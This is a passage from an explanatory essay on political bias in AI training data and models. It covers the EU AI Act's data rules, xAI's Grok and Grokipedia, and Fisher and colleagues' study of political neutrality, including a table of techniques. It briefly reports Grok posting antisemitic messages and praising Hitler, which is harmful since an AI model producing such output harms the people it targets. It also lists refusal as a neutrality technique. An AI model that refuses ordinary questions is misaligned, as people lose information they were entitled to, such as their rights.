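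The article also doesn't specify what the data should measure. In the hiring example, the table of who stayed and the table of who met the sales target were both free of errors, and either could be relevant to the firm's purpose. But developers must consider and document their assumptions about what the data represent, so a firm using the first table would at least have to write down that it had assumed employees who stayed were good at the job.

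These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of other products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. Developers need such data to equalise accuracy.

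The Act has a different rule for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. They must publish a summary of their training data, including the websites that supplied the most text, but they don't have to balance the data politically. The summary is meant to help outsiders judge the data by showing where it came from. But a list of websites wouldn't help much with state propaganda, because most of what Waight and colleagues found had spread beyond known government and news sites.

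### Musk's plan to correct everything

In June 2025 Musk announced that his company xAI would use its model Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain Grok on the result. He complained that models trained on uncorrected data had learned too much garbage, and he asked users of his social network X to submit "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true.

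This plan treats correcting a text as a technical job, which it often is. A wrong boiling point on a chemistry page is wrong for everybody. But deciding what information is missing is much harder. A politician's biography could leave out a scandal or a successful reform and still be true in every sentence. Someone has to decide what to include, and people with different politics will often decide differently. Much of Grok's training also came from the uncorrected text, so it might not detect an error that most of its sources shared.

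In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI apologised and blamed instructions it had given the bot rather than the underlying model, so this episode is weak evidence about rewritten training data. In October xAI launched Grokipedia with about 885,000 articles written by Grok, many of which closely followed Wikipedia's.

Elbouanani and colleagues' experiment suggests that training a model on Grokipedia rather than Wikipedia makes it less favourable to left-wing users. Musk could reasonably call that removing a bias, but a critic could answer that the Grokipedia models had learned a different bias, which happened to offset one they already had. xAI doesn't release Grok's training text, so outsiders can't check whether it has carried out the rest of the plan.

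### Neutrality by degrees

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no rule could make a model completely neutral. It defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Moving to the centre doesn't make a model neutral, the paper says, because moderate views are a political position too. It adds that neutrality depends on values such as tolerance, which not everybody shares, and that saying nothing favours whichever side is stronger. Green makes a similar claim about the status quo.

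Someone who thinks even-handedness is a workable standard can accept much of this. A referee only needs to apply the same rules to both teams, not stand halfway between them. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge a similar argument that we may be able to justify political principles without assuming that one way of life is better than another, provided we admit that this approach itself depends on values such as tolerance. That seems a small concession, because people who ask for neutral AI rarely want it to be neutral about tolerance.

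Engineers can test a model for even-handedness by giving it pairs of requests, as OMB suggests. They might ask for one speech in favour of a higher minimum wage and another against it, then compare how long, well argued and hedged they are. This works less well if one side has much better evidence. A model that gave equal time to the claim that vaccines cause autism would mislead people, so somebody has to decide which questions are open.

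Fisher and colleagues had to decide how a model should answer different questions in their own experiment. They thought it should present several viewpoints on questions of political opinion but answer directly when asked about the rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of the questions about rights directly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of them, contrary to what the researchers wanted. A government that rejects part of the Declaration might prefer Claude's answers. Fisher and colleagues call their choices subjective.

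On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o gave several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. So some models are more even-handed than others, and researchers can measure the difference, though not very precisely, because GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and people checked only 15 answers per set of questions, with 75% agreement.

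Fisher and colleagues therefore recommend approximating neutrality and describe eight ways to do so.

| Technique | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | People may not find out, for example, what their rights are |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts instead of an answer | Stating the current budget may seem to endorse it |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
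| Output transparency | A label warns that an answer is biased | The answer can still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and similar topics alike | It can't tailor answers to a user's needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own views | It may reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's general leanings | The leanings remain |
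| Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among models with different leanings | Contradictory answers may confuse people |

Uniform and reflective neutrality require nearly opposite behaviour, so a law that simply demanded "neutrality" wouldn't tell a developer which to build.

Some of these techniques would also work for datasets. A developer could leave out political text, which resembles refusal, or collect writing from every reasonable side. Collecting from every side raises the same problem as making a dataset "representative". The developer could include the same number of documents from each side or match the share of people who hold each view, and these methods would usually produce different datasets.

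Fisher and colleagues also propose a "political nutrition label" describing a model's leanings and their possible sources, including its training data. Different countries would have different labels. This may be the most practical idea for datasets, because people could use the label without first agreeing on the ideal mixture. Whoever wrote the label would still have to decide where the centre was, but if the label explained that choice, readers who disagreed could take it into account.

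### What is left for the engineer

An engineer can argue that once a rule names a standard, the political decision is over and her job is just to meet the standard. This argument is better for some tasks than others. In the Chinese check, counting whether 96% of the 4,000 sampled items passed is a technical job, but people first have to use political judgement to mark the items. A developer who follows Article 10 still has to choose between two defensible datasets of emergency calls, and a company that sells to GSA has to guess what the government will test for.

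Lawmakers could set a more precise rule, for example that error rates for any two language groups differ by no more than one percentage point. With only 10,000 recordings, the emergency-call developer would then have to aim for equal accuracy, and anyone with the test results could check whether she had achieved it. The dataset would be as political as before by Lasswell's definition, because native speakers would still get a worse service so that other people could have a better one. But Florman would probably approve, since elected representatives would have made that choice rather than the developer on her own.

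Some people in the industry help to write these rules, and engineers who do so can't say that the politics were somebody else's job. The organisations that drafted China's standard include Baidu, DeepSeek and parts of Alibaba and Huawei. In Europe, companies help to write the technical standards that developers will be able to follow to show that they comply with Article 10.

A rule can also be precise and bad. Officials in apartheid South Africa were applying the law when they sorted people into racial groups. More exact legal definitions could have made the sorting more consistent, but would not have made it less political.

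Following one government's rule can also make it harder to follow another's. Suppose a company wants to sell the same model to American agencies and offer it to the public in China. The American agencies require historical accuracy, while the Chinese standard requires developers to exclude anything that harms the national image. OMB lets agencies ask whether a seller has changed a model to comply with a foreign government's regulations, so the company might have to tell an American agency what it changed to meet the Chinese standard. It could train two models on different data or give up one market, but neither government's standard covers that choice.
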